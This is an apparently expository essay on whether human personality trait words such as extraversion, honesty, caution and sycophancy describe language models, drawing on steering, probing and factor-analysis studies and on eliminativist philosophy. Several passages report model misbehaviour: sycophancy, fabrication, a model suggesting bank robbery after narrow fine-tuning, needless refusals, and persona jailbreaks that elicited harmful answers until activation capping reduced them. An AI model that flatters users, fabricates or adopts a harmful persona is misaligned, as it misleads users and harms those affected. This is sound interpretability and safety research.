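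Zare proposes a way to distinguish a stable disposition from a temporary effect. Experimenters would steer a model, then stop and see whether it returned to its usual responses in new contexts. They would compare it with a second model that normally behaves the same way for a different reason, such as a prompt telling it to stay calm. If both recovered equally well, the test wouldn't have distinguished a trained disposition from obedience to a prompt. Recovery also wouldn't show that the disposition was good, since a cruel character can be as stable as a kind one.

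The test is hard to run on a language model because the text it wrote while steered remains in the conversation. A model that has just written a frantic plan may stay frantic because it is reading that plan. Experimenters could check this by giving the same text to an unsteered copy. If the copy became just as frantic, the desperation would have persisted through the transcript rather than a lasting change in the model.

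## Whether a model's main axes match human personality traits

People's traits are correlated. Someone who talks a lot, for example, is more likely than average to enjoy parties. Psychologists have used these correlations to reduce thousands of trait words to a few broad dimensions. If the trait directions inside a language model reduced to the same dimensions, that would be some reason to think that human personality words apply to it. Researchers have mapped hundreds of trait and character directions, and whether they find a match depends heavily on which human data they use for comparison.

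### Where the Big Five come from

The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a list of about 18,000 trait terms that Allport and Odbert published in 1936. Over half a century, researchers used factor analysis to reduce the terms to five dimensions, though studies across several languages also support a six-factor alternative called HEXACO.

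Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each trait word, and looks for columns that rise and fall together. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a remainder specific to the word:

x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e

Here x is a person's score on one word, f₁ and f₂ are that person's standing on the factors, λ₁ and λ₂ are the word's weights, called loadings, and e is the part of the score the factors don't explain. Suppose "talkative" loads 0.8 on one factor, "outgoing" loads 0.7 on the same factor, and neither depends on any other factor. If scores are standardized, the two words should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If "tidy" and "punctual" correlate with each other but not with these two, explaining their correlation requires a second factor. Psychologists name each factor after seeing which words load on it, much as researchers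 name SAE features.

A factor therefore describes differences between people. If everyone were equally talkative and outgoing, no extraversion factor would appear, no matter how talkative they were. A pattern across people also need not hold within one person. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting heart rate, but anyone's heart rate rises during exercise.

### One model playing many characters

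The closest parallel to this research would compare many models. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models a Big Five questionnaire and found significant differences on four of the five traits. But six models are far too few to derive factors from. Jung, Lutz and colleagues also found that models' questionnaire answers can predict their behavior poorly.

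Most researchers instead have a single model play many characters and compare its activations across them. The characters stand in for the people, but they all come from one set of weights, so the results show how that model represents differences between characters. This may have little to do with how models differ from each other.

The main axes can also depend on which characters researchers choose. Suppose activations have two entries, one for how realistic a character is and one for how kind. A kind consultant is at (5, 1), a harsh consultant at (5, −1), a kind ghost at (−5, 1) and a harsh ghost at (−5, −1). The variance is 25 along the first entry and 1 along the second, so the main axis separates consultants from ghosts. Without the ghosts, the main axis is kindness. Psychologists can reduce this problem by sampling from a real population, but there is no natural population of characters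 for a model to play.

### Reading and steering the Big Five

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a character description. They then had the model answer ten unrelated questions in keeping with each description, and used linear regression to find the directions in its activations that best predicted the scores.

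The directions also worked on adjectives from outside the questionnaire, cleanly separating those associated with the high end of each trait from those associated with the low end. This suggests that each direction covers a range of related words, not just the wording of ten statements.

Steering was less successful. When the model had to pick five of ten statements that described it, steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices from introverted statements to extraverted ones. But when the prompt also described an extravert, steering had no effect at any strength. Steering also seemed to have little effect on the model's answers to open questions.

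Frising and Balcells's method may be partly to blame, because they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found that Big Five steering was strongest when they added the vector at every token of the reply, and weaker when they skipped tokens. The type of direction probably matters too, since directions that work well for detecting a trait often work poorly for steering it. *The Steerable Self* reports that, in small Llama models, activation addition both raised and lowered Big Five traits, while steering with probe directions was unreliable.

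Frising and Balcells's five directions were nearly perpendicular, which they take as a sign that the model has several separate trait axes. This is weak evidence, because even unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in such a large space. Each regression also had too little data to single out one direction. It set 8,192 weights from at most 41 points per question, because a total over ten five-point items can take only 41 values and they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score.

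They also computed the directions along which activations varied most, without using the trait scores. These were almost perpendicular to the trait directions found at the last token, and steering with them didn't work reliably. So in this experiment, the largest differences in the model's activations didn't correspond to any of the Big Five.

### Forcing correlated directions apart

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* computed each trait's direction by subtracting the model's average activations on 5,000 texts low in the trait from its average on 5,000 texts high in it. These directions were far from perpendicular. The table gives their cosine similarities.

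| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.48 |

If we reverse neuroticism to get emotional stability, every number in the table is positive. The directions may share a component for being an appealing person, like the halo effect in the schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates.

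The study also reports that three principal components account for 93 to 96 percent of the variation among the five directions, and concludes that personality occupies a small shared space. But standard principal component analysis of five directions gives at most four components, and three of them would account for 75 percent even if the directions were perpendicular and equally long. The reported figure is therefore less striking than it sounds.

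When the researchers forced all five directions to be perpendicular, steering became much weaker. They suggest that the traits share structure the model needs to write coherently. But some loss follows from the geometry alone. The openness and extraversion directions have a cosine similarity of 0.68, so removing the extraversion direction from the openness direction leaves √(1 − 0.68²), or about 73 percent, of its length. Even when rescaled to the original length, the new vector moves activations only 73 percent as far along the original openness direction. Only a larger loss would suggest that the shared part matters more than the rest.

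A follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), again found substantial dependence between Big Five directions, this time in a Llama and a Mistral model. Yet separating directions can help when steering several traits at once. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors for different traits interfere when simply added together, and makes them perpendicular to prevent this. These results are compatible, because making the vectors perpendicular can reduce interference between traits while also weakening the effect on each one.

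Separating two trait directions doesn't make up for examples missing from the data. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. The researchers wrote each text to show only one of the two traits, but hardly any of the texts were warm without also being sycophantic. A direction derived from them provides little evidence of how the model represents a warm person who disagrees with you.

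### A test against a two-factor model

The Big Five traits are correlated with one another in people. One account, the Big Two, groups them into two broader factors. Stability combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and plasticity combines extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues tested whether steering reproduces this pattern in 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each trait up and down at ten strengths and tracked all five trait scores as the model generated answers about what it would do in everyday situations, such as seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog.

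For each pair of traits, they calculated four correlations, two from steering the first trait up and down and two from steering the second. A model counted as matching the human pattern for that pair only if all the available correlations had the right sign.

| Pair | Expected relation | Models that matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise together | 10 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Move oppositely | 9 of 13 |
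| Extraversion and openness | Rise together | 4 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Move oppositely | 1 of 13 |

Overall, 24 of the 52 cases (46 percent) matched, and no model matched on all four pairs. Blas and colleagues suggest this may reflect a gap between what models learn and human psychology.

The overall percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. By chance, all four signs would be right in 6 percent of cases if they were independent, and in 50 percent if they were always right or wrong together. The differences between pairs are more informative, especially the near-total failure for neuroticism and conscientiousness, although some of those cases had too few usable trends to compare.

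Even so, the Big Two describe differences between people, whereas steering resembles making one person more neurotic and watching how conscientious they become. Two traits can be correlated positively across people but negatively within one person, or the reverse. For example, people who exercise more tend to have lower resting heart rates, but a person's heart rate rises during exercise. A model that imitated people perfectly could therefore fail this test.

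Other evidence on the same pair does fit the human pattern. In the cosine table above, all four pairs have the signs that the Big Two predict, including −0.41 for neuroticism and conscientiousness. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering toward "nervous" raised a model's nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. The studies used different models and texts, but anxiety and carelessness seem to be linked in at least some models.

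### The Assistant Axis

Unlike the Big Five studies, which started from human traits, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in *The Assistant Axis* for the main differences between the characters a model can play, and named them afterward. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama-3.3-70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role.

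A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then subtracted the overall average and ran principal component analysis. It took 4 components to account for 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

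The first component arranged the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. Lu and colleagues then located each model's ordinary replies, given without a role, on the top ten components. These replies lay only 3 percent of the range from one end of the first component, but at least 27 percent from either end of the other nine. They concluded that the first component roughly measures how close a character is to the Assistant.

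The later components were less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ranged from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ranged from informal to systematic roles.

Lu and colleagues wanted a direction that other researchers could compute in any model, so they subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the default replies. They call the result the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. This is better evidence than the contrast alone, because the first component came from an analysis that didn't include the default replies.

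Steering along the axis changed how much the models behaved like the Assistant. The researchers gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as economist and debugger, and asked who they were. Qwen answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba when it wasn't steered, but that it was an economist born in São Paulo when it was steered away from the Assistant. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

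The researchers also tried jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, which succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time. Steering toward the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer, often because the model answered the question in a harmless way. Lu and colleagues then developed a gentler intervention called activation capping:

h' = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If the projection v·h is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

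Models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position. In Zare's terms, then, a position on the axis is more like a passing state than a lasting trait.

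### What the axis measures

Closeness to the Assistant isn't one of the Big Five personality traits. Its nearest human equivalent may be how closely someone is keeping to a professional role, as a doctor does at work but may not at home. That varies from hour to hour, so a questionnaire about what people are like in general could easily miss it.

The choice of roles may have affected the result, as the ghosts did in the two-number example. As a check, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. One end of the first component had traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious, and the other had flippant, mercurial and bitter. Because the trait list contained no ghosts, this result supports their interpretation.

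But the trait version also resembles the human factor of stability. Post-training aims to produce a calm, diligent and friendly Assistant, so "stability" and "closeness to the Assistant" fit most of the same characters. The exceptions are characters who are calm but nothing like an assistant. In Llama, hermits are near the end of the role component farthest from the Assistant, together with ghosts. Hermits are presumably calmer than most people, so "stability" is the less accurate name for the role component.

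The axis doesn't measure goodness either. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant did correlate with more harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52).

Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added it to the base versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive or professional work, such as a therapist's, and described themselves as friendlier. The main components of base Gemma were also close to those of the chat version, and the first components had a cosine similarity of 0.93. This is weaker evidence, because the base model was processing text written by the chat version.

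*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in two models, gives some further support for an axis centered on the Assistant. In a Qwen model, steering raised the scores for "hyperbolic" and "impolite" by about 40 points on average but slightly lowered those for "respectful" and "dependable". Steering mostly brought out traits that depart from the model's trained manner. But a model that is already very respectful has little room to become more so, which could explain much of the difference.

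### Whether a mismatch counts against trait words

A model could be honest or impulsive even if its traits combined in ways that human traits rarely do. Height and weight go together in people, and though they might not in a collection of foam and bronze statues, every statue still has both. Such a mismatch is a reason not to assume that human patterns hold in models, for example that a more anxious model will also be more careless, but it doesn't show that "anxious" is the wrong word.

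The analogy is weaker for the Big Five because extraversion is itself a factor. We can measure height without knowing weight, but "extraversion" refers to the tendency of talkativeness, sociability and assertiveness to occur together. If steering made a model more talkative but no more sociable, "talkative" would still be a good description of the change, but "extraverted" would not.

A mismatch within a trait is therefore more damaging than one between traits. Blas and colleagues tested only relations between traits. Frising and Balcells's adjective test is better evidence of whether each trait is coherent, and its result was favorable, but it tested how the model represents words. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the directions that changed a model's descriptions of itself were separate from those that changed its risky choices.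 A Big Five trait could be coherent in a model's self-descriptions but not in its behavior.

Enough mismatches between traits could also matter. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct's connections to other things partly define it. If a state called neuroticism had almost none of its usual connections in a model, researchers would have good reason to doubt that the name fits.

### Geometry learned from words

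A close match with human structure wouldn't settle the question either. Geng and colleagues found one using different human data: people's impressions of fictional characters. In an online quiz, 3.4 million volunteers had rated characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of scales across 2,000 characters. They then computed 385 trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and correlated those with each other.

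The two tables of correlations agreed at 0.77, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms. The model's two main axes, which together accounted for 59 percent of the variance, looked like intellectual competence and social warmth. In 1968, psychologists had found similar axes in people's impressions of others.

Some of the agreement may come from the prompts. To get a direction for "cunning", Geng and colleagues told the model to play a character people had rated as very cunning, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. If people also rate such characters as cold, the "cunning" direction can also include coldness. On 220 traits for which they could compare methods, leaving out the characters' names lowered the agreement from 0.78 to 0.64, so most of it doesn't depend on the names.

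The competence axis could also be called an axis of resemblance to the Assistant. The traits at its high end include knowledgeable, precise and diligent, which describe a good AI assistant as well as a clever person. Checking where brilliant villains fall on the axis could help decide between the names, since they are highly competent but very unlike the Assistant.

A more basic objection is that the human-like arrangement may only reflect how people use words. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) measured similarities between adjectives in language models, without having a model play characters or make choices. Its first three factors closely matched those from people's ratings of themselves and others, with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, although it recovered neuroticism and openness only weakly. A model could therefore learn much of the human structure from text that describes the same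 people as "kind" and "friendly", however the model itself behaves. The same explanation could apply to the pleasantness and intensity axes of emotion vectors, and to the Jungian-looking layout that Zai and colleagues found.

Human personality research faces a version of this objection. The Big Five also began with trait words, and in 1980 Shweder and D'Andrade argued that people who rate others from memory partly report which words are similar in meaning. Psychologists can respond by checking ratings against people's behavior. Geng and colleagues made a similar check, using their directions to infer the personalities of 256 new characters from their dialogue. The results agreed with human ratings for 95 percent of the characters, but only moderately, with a median correlation of 0.33 across all traits.

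The model rated Little John as cold and selfish because of his blunt lines, although people rate him as a warm companion. The directions picked up how a character talks, so they can fail when that differs from what the character is like.

The structure may still matter even if the model learned it from text, because text describes how people behave as well as what they say. A model that learned that anxious people make careless mistakes might make such mistakes itself when playing an anxious character. Researchers could test this by removing the component shared by the nervousness and carelessness directions from an unsteered model working on a stressful task. The shared component would be affecting behavior if the model then made fewer careless errors and also sounded less nervous, whereas a change in wording alone would mean that the component reflects only word choice.

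## Keeping, splitting or dropping trait words that features cut across

Suppose removing the component shared by nervousness and carelessness changed only a model's choice of words, and tests of "honest", "sycophantic" and the other trait words gave no better results. Eliminativists would say that these words belong to a false theory and that serious explanations of the model should not use them. Philosophers developed this argument about people, mainly about their beliefs and desires, and only part of it applies to the traits of language models.

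### The case against folk psychology

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argues that everyday talk about the mind amounts to an empirical theory, which he calls folk psychology. Its terms get their meaning from the theory's laws, such as the law that anyone who fears an outcome wants it not to happen. Cronbach and Meehl held a similar view of psychologists' constructs. But if a theory is false enough, the things it describes don't exist.

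Churchland thinks folk psychology is in serious trouble. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how someone catches a fly ball on the run, and that it has barely improved since the ancient Greeks. Worst of all, in his view, its categories show no sign of fitting in with neuroscience. He concludes that we should take seriously the possibility of eliminating the theory, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is false.

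The weakest of these complaints is that trait words leave much unexplained. "Honest" doesn't explain why training on bad car advice leads a model to suggest robbing a bank, but it may still be true of some models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, defenders of folk psychology reply that a theory can leave a lot unexplained without being radically false. They add that folk psychology isn't stagnant, because it has inspired productive research.

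In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stephen Stich objected to the way folk psychology sorts beliefs by what they are about. He argued that this is vague, ignores differences that affect what a belief causes, and fails for very young children and people with mental illness. Horgan and Woodward, who defended folk psychology, took him to be arguing that if a mature science of the mind has no states that match beliefs, then nobody has beliefs. That conclusion needs a further step, as Stich himself noted, since chairs and clothing exist even though they are poor categories for a science.

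Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to supply the missing step with a small neural network. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Everything it learned was in 73 numbers: 64 weights between the inputs and the hidden units, four weights between those and the output, and five biases. Each number helped encode many sentences, so no part of the network stood for "Dogs have fur". When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", it differed from the first throughout.

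Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the train home, and Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and either fact would be enough. Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology assumes there is an answer to the question of which belief he used. For their network, the corresponding question has no clear meaning. They left open whether human memory works like the network, but concluded that if it does, there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat.

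When someone returns a lost wallet, we assume there is a fact about whether they did it out of honesty or because a police officer was watching. The same question arises when a model gives a true answer that its instructions also call for. If truth and obedience had no separate effects anywhere inside the model, it would make little sense to say that it answered out of honesty. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained suggests that Llama represents the two separately, at least for plain facts.

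Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden but separate encoding for each proposition. An objection in the same paper applies to trait directions, though they may look like such encodings. Critics had suggested that a belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units while the network processes the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this pattern disappears when the network moves on, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Activity along an honesty direction is similarly short-lived. To find a separate encoding for a lasting trait, researchers would have to show that they can edit the model's weights to change its honesty without changing much else.

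### Replies from different machinery and from behavior

Functionalists reply that a state's causal role matters, not its material, so systems with different parts can share the same state. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Mechanical and electronic calculators, for example, have quite different parts, but both can add. Similarly, honesty might depend on one direction in Llama, five in Qwen and no single direction in Claude, and the word could still be true of all three.

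Churchland answered with a parody to show that this defense would work equally well for any theory, however bad. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, one of which they named mercury. An alchemist faced with modern chemistry could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, a disposition to shine, to melt when heated and so on. Substances with different chemistry could then share this state, and no discovery about atoms could refute the theory.

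The parody shows that redefining a trait by its effects isn't enough, because the effects also have to occur together. "Honest" would be a poor category if a model's willingness to admit mistakes didn't help us predict whether it also reports its sources accurately or resists pressure to agree. Researchers have to test whether these behaviors occur together by observing what models do, because they can't infer it from the discovery that two models use different mechanisms.

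Others deny that trait words ever referred to machinery. Schwitzgebel thinks they describe how someone is disposed to act and react, and Gilbert Ryle argued something similar in the 1940s. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a related comparison with tables and chairs, which exist even if a more basic science has no category for middle-sized objects. Eliminativists reply that they only need to show that a word sets requirements nothing meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of cherubs, which presumably never belonged to a scientific theory, though that is no reason to think they might exist. This reply threatens "honest" less, because most of the word's requirements concern behavior.

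A failed search for a matching structure isn't enough to reject a trait word, because the same standard would count against human trait words. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* notes that the Big Five don't map robustly onto measures of brain structure such as cortical thickness, yet few people would conclude that nobody is extraverted. A failed search in a model is more informative, though, because these brain measures are crude compared with a complete record of a model's activations.

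Some critics argue that eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it must believe it. Eliminativists respond that this assumes the psychology they reject. Either way, the objection gives no reason to keep trait words for models, because one can deny that a model is honest or extraverted without denying that one has beliefs.

### Five outcomes for a trait word

Astronomers kept the concept of a planet after the Copernican revolution, although earlier astronomers had been badly wrong about planets, whereas chemists abandoned phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule explains which concepts are kept when a theory changes, and Stich later doubted that anyone could find one. The table gives five outcomes for a trait word, including some between keeping it unchanged and eliminating it, with a result that would support each.

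| Outcome | Supporting result | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the word | Disabling one structure removes most of the behavior the word covers, including in new settings, and changes little else. | Honesty, if a general direction passed this test |
| Split it | Researchers can change one part of what the word covers and leave another part alone. | Caution, into recognizing harm and declining |
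| Merge it with another | Even in texts designed to separate two traits, every intervention changes both about equally. | Extraversion and openness |
| Limit it to a context | A structure predicts and controls the behavior in some settings but not in others. | Honesty about plain facts in short conversations |
| Drop it | No structure does better than ones found for invented traits, and the word doesn't help to predict behavior either. | Jung's eight functions |

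The examples in the table are tentative. Extraversion and openness are included because their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.68 in one study, but the texts used to compute those directions may have contained few outgoing people who lacked curiosity. Researchers would have to write texts about such people, and about curious people who avoid company, before concluding that one word is enough to describe both traits in a model.

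A word can be useful without matching any structure, so it should be dropped only if it is neither useful nor matched to a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "weed". Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, which is subjective and cuts across natural kinds of plant. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued similarly that fear and anger can be automatic responses with an evolutionary basis, while jealousy and shame depend more on complex thoughts and culture. He concluded that scientists should replace the general category of emotion with narrower ones, though people can still really be afraid or ashamed.

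### How psychologists divided memory

Memory is the best-known case of a psychological word that researchers have split. *Learning to remember* describes the patient H.M., who had parts of both temporal lobes removed at age 27 to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form memories of new experiences, but he could still learn new skills, such as drawing while looking in a mirror. Psychologists regarded motor memory as a special case, so they didn't see at first how much this mattered. Later studies found that people with amnesia could also learn many kinds of perceptual and cognitive skills.

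Researchers now distinguish declarative memory, the conscious recollection of facts and events, from non-declarative memory, which includes skills. *The cinema-cognition dialogue* attributes the distinction's popularity partly to the different brain circuits that serve the two. Cassel, Cassel and Manning (2012), in *From Augustine of Hippo’s Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, describe half a century of evidence for several memory systems rather than one general function.

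Psychologists kept the general word "memory" and added narrower terms that better predict what a patient will still be able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses memory as a counterexample to the view that a category should be dropped just because it covers several kinds of thing.

### The dispute over categories in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have also considered merging categories. In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) ask whether finding a word and recalling an event are as separate as researchers have assumed. Some patients have lost one ability and kept the other. But three people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus also named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people. Electrical recordings of the brain show similar changes during both kinds of retrieval, including weaker rhythms between about 8 and 25 cycles per second.

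More data may not settle whether to keep, split or drop a trait word. Piai and colleagues explain that one brain area serves many mental abilities and one ability uses many areas. Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on how much detail one ignores. For example, two tasks might activate the same area in a scan but produce different electrical activity there. Researchers must also decide where a mechanism ends, such as whether activity just before a picture appears is part of finding the word or only prepares for it. They have to base these decisions on their existing ideas about which ability a task measures.

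Anyone comparing directions in a model has to make similar decisions. Luikham's directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.52, so they could count as one structure or two. A single word may be enough for detecting fabrication, while preventing it may require two. Piai and colleagues tentatively suggest that there may be no single correct set of mental categories, and that the best set may depend on one's goals.

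Inferring dishonesty from activity along a direction that also responds to disobedience is the same kind of mistake that brain imaging researchers have made. Early studies found that the anterior cingulate cortex responded to conflict in a task, as when two answers compete. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, many papers then treated activity there as a sign of conflict, until it emerged that physical or mental effort activates the same region even without conflict.

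### Harmfulness and refusal

Models with safety training decline harmful requests, and earlier research had found a direction that controls refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, reports a separate direction for how harmful the model takes a request to be.

Steering a model toward either harmfulness or refusal can make it decline a harmless request, so counting refusals can't show that the directions differ. The researchers added a question to each request, such as whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Steering toward harmfulness changed this to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request dangerous, while steering toward refusal generally left the answer unchanged.

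The harmfulness result is strong evidence, because we wouldn't expect a direction that only produced refusals to produce "Certainly". The refusal result is harder to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so steering could have favored that word whatever the model judged. Researchers could check this with neutral labels, asking the model to answer A if the request is harmful and B if it isn't, and swapping the labels half the time.

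If the result holds up, a model's refusal can change while its judgment of harm stays the same. We can't conclude that the judgment can change without the refusal, since steering toward harmfulness changed both. But we should expect both to change if the judgment is one of the causes of the refusal. Someone who comes to think a bridge is unsafe will usually also decline to cross it, even though the belief and the decision are different states.

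A trait word like "cautious" needs splitting. A model that declines many requests might be too quick to judge them dangerous, or it might decline even requests it judges harmless. To reduce needless refusals, a developer would need to correct the model's judgment in the first case and how it gets from judgment to reply in the second.

Ordinary language already separates refusing to do something from judging it harmful, since people can refuse to do things they consider harmless. The confusion came from treating a direction named after refusal as a measure of harmfulness. The split therefore gives eliminativists little support, because the model's internal structure fits the everyday distinction. The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. If the directions for two risks had almost nothing in common,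 a single word for judging harm might also be too broad.

### Sycophancy as a mixture of traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy is a mixture of more basic traits. They take these from HEXACO, whose six factors are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. One example is

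v(sycophancy) ≈ v(agreeableness) − v(conscientiousness)

where both trait directions have length 1. They also propose finer mixtures for different kinds of sycophancy. Deferential agreement might combine flexibility and sentimentality with a lack of inquisitiveness, and should sound warm. Status-conscious compliance might combine social self-esteem and patience with a lack of modesty, and should involve more calculated flattery.

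The evidence is preliminary. Jain and colleagues made 200 contrasting pairs of texts for each trait and for sycophancy, then computed directions in four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report only cosine similarities between the directions. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no similarity to conscientiousness, openness or emotionality. They had not yet tested the trait mixtures by steering, though they planned to.

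These results don't fit the example formula. If k is the cosine similarity between agreeableness and conscientiousness, the formula implies that the cosine similarity between sycophancy and conscientiousness is

−√((1 − k) / 2)

This equals −0.71 if the two trait directions are perpendicular, and −0.58 if k is 0.33, the value in the earlier table of Big Five directions. It would be −0.1 only if k were 0.98, which would make agreeableness and conscientiousness almost the same direction.

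The finer mixtures have problems too. Three of the five contain a part of emotionality, although the direction for a part can differ from the direction for the whole trait. Sycophancy also correlated notably with honesty-humility, and Jain and colleagues suggest this is because modesty makes a model more sycophantic. But their mixture for status-conscious compliance subtracts modesty, and in HEXACO, people low in honesty-humility flatter others to get what they want.

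A shared style could explain the link between sycophancy and extraversion. Sycophantic and extraverted texts are both likely to sound enthusiastic, so both directions may include enthusiasm, as the arrow (2, 3) included length. Jain and colleagues plan to use more varied language and styles to reduce this kind of overlap.

A better test would remove everything in the sycophancy direction that lies along the six trait directions. If steering with the removed part changed sycophancy and steering equally hard with the remainder didn't, the traits would account for the effect. If the remainder worked as well as the original direction, the original's similarity to extraversion would be incidental. Researchers should repeat the test with six unrelated directions, because some of those might also control sycophancy, as the "loving" and "calm" emotion vectors do.

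### Whether a composite trait is less real

Sycophancy could be a real trait even if it has parts. In HEXACO, extraversion covers social self-esteem, social boldness, sociability and liveliness, so anyone who dismissed composite traits would have to dismiss extraversion too. A combination deserves its own name if it behaves in ways that its parts don't. Water, for example, puts out fires, although it consists of hydrogen, which burns, and oxygen, which makes other things burn faster. Sycophancy would meet this standard if eagerness to please and carelessness about facts each had little effect alone but together made a model endorse false claims.

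The case is different if several unrelated mixtures each produce sycophancy. Sycophancy would then be like fever, which can result from flu or malaria. Doctors still take patients' temperatures, but they need a narrower diagnosis to choose a treatment. Researchers have found that different attention heads are involved in different kinds of sycophantic agreement, which gives this picture some support. "Sycophantic" could remain a good description of what users see even if no single intervention stopped the behavior.

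### When a new term is better

A technical term improves on the old word if it correctly predicts cases the old word gets wrong, including cases nobody used in choosing the term. For example, "whichever answer was already more likely" described one steering vector better than "correctness" did. "Closeness to the Assistant" connects facts that no everyday trait word connects, such as a model inventing a human birthplace and becoming more likely to give harmful answers.

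*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) attempts something similar on a larger scale. It groups sparse features into larger units, modeled on the brain's functional regions, and links these units to an atlas of cognitive functions and capabilities. Because the grouping starts from the model's own features, it could reveal categories that nobody had a word for. But the atlas describes the units using functions that people already recognize, and researchers still have to test whether each description fits.

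A new term can also be less useful for comparing models. A feature number refers to one SAE trained on one model, and another SAE may have no matching feature. But anyone can ask whether two models are honest, even if the models work differently inside or their developers keep the weights secret. Dropping the word "honest" would make it harder to ask this question and to apply what people already know about the signs of dishonesty.

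Everyday words also express standards. If "honest" meant only a high reading along some vector, a model that lied while the reading was high would count as honest by definition. Churchland doesn't think this evaluative side protects folk psychology, because people might come to value different things once they understood minds better. That is possible, but they would still need words for what they valued, and they couldn't tell from a list of features which behavior is acceptable.
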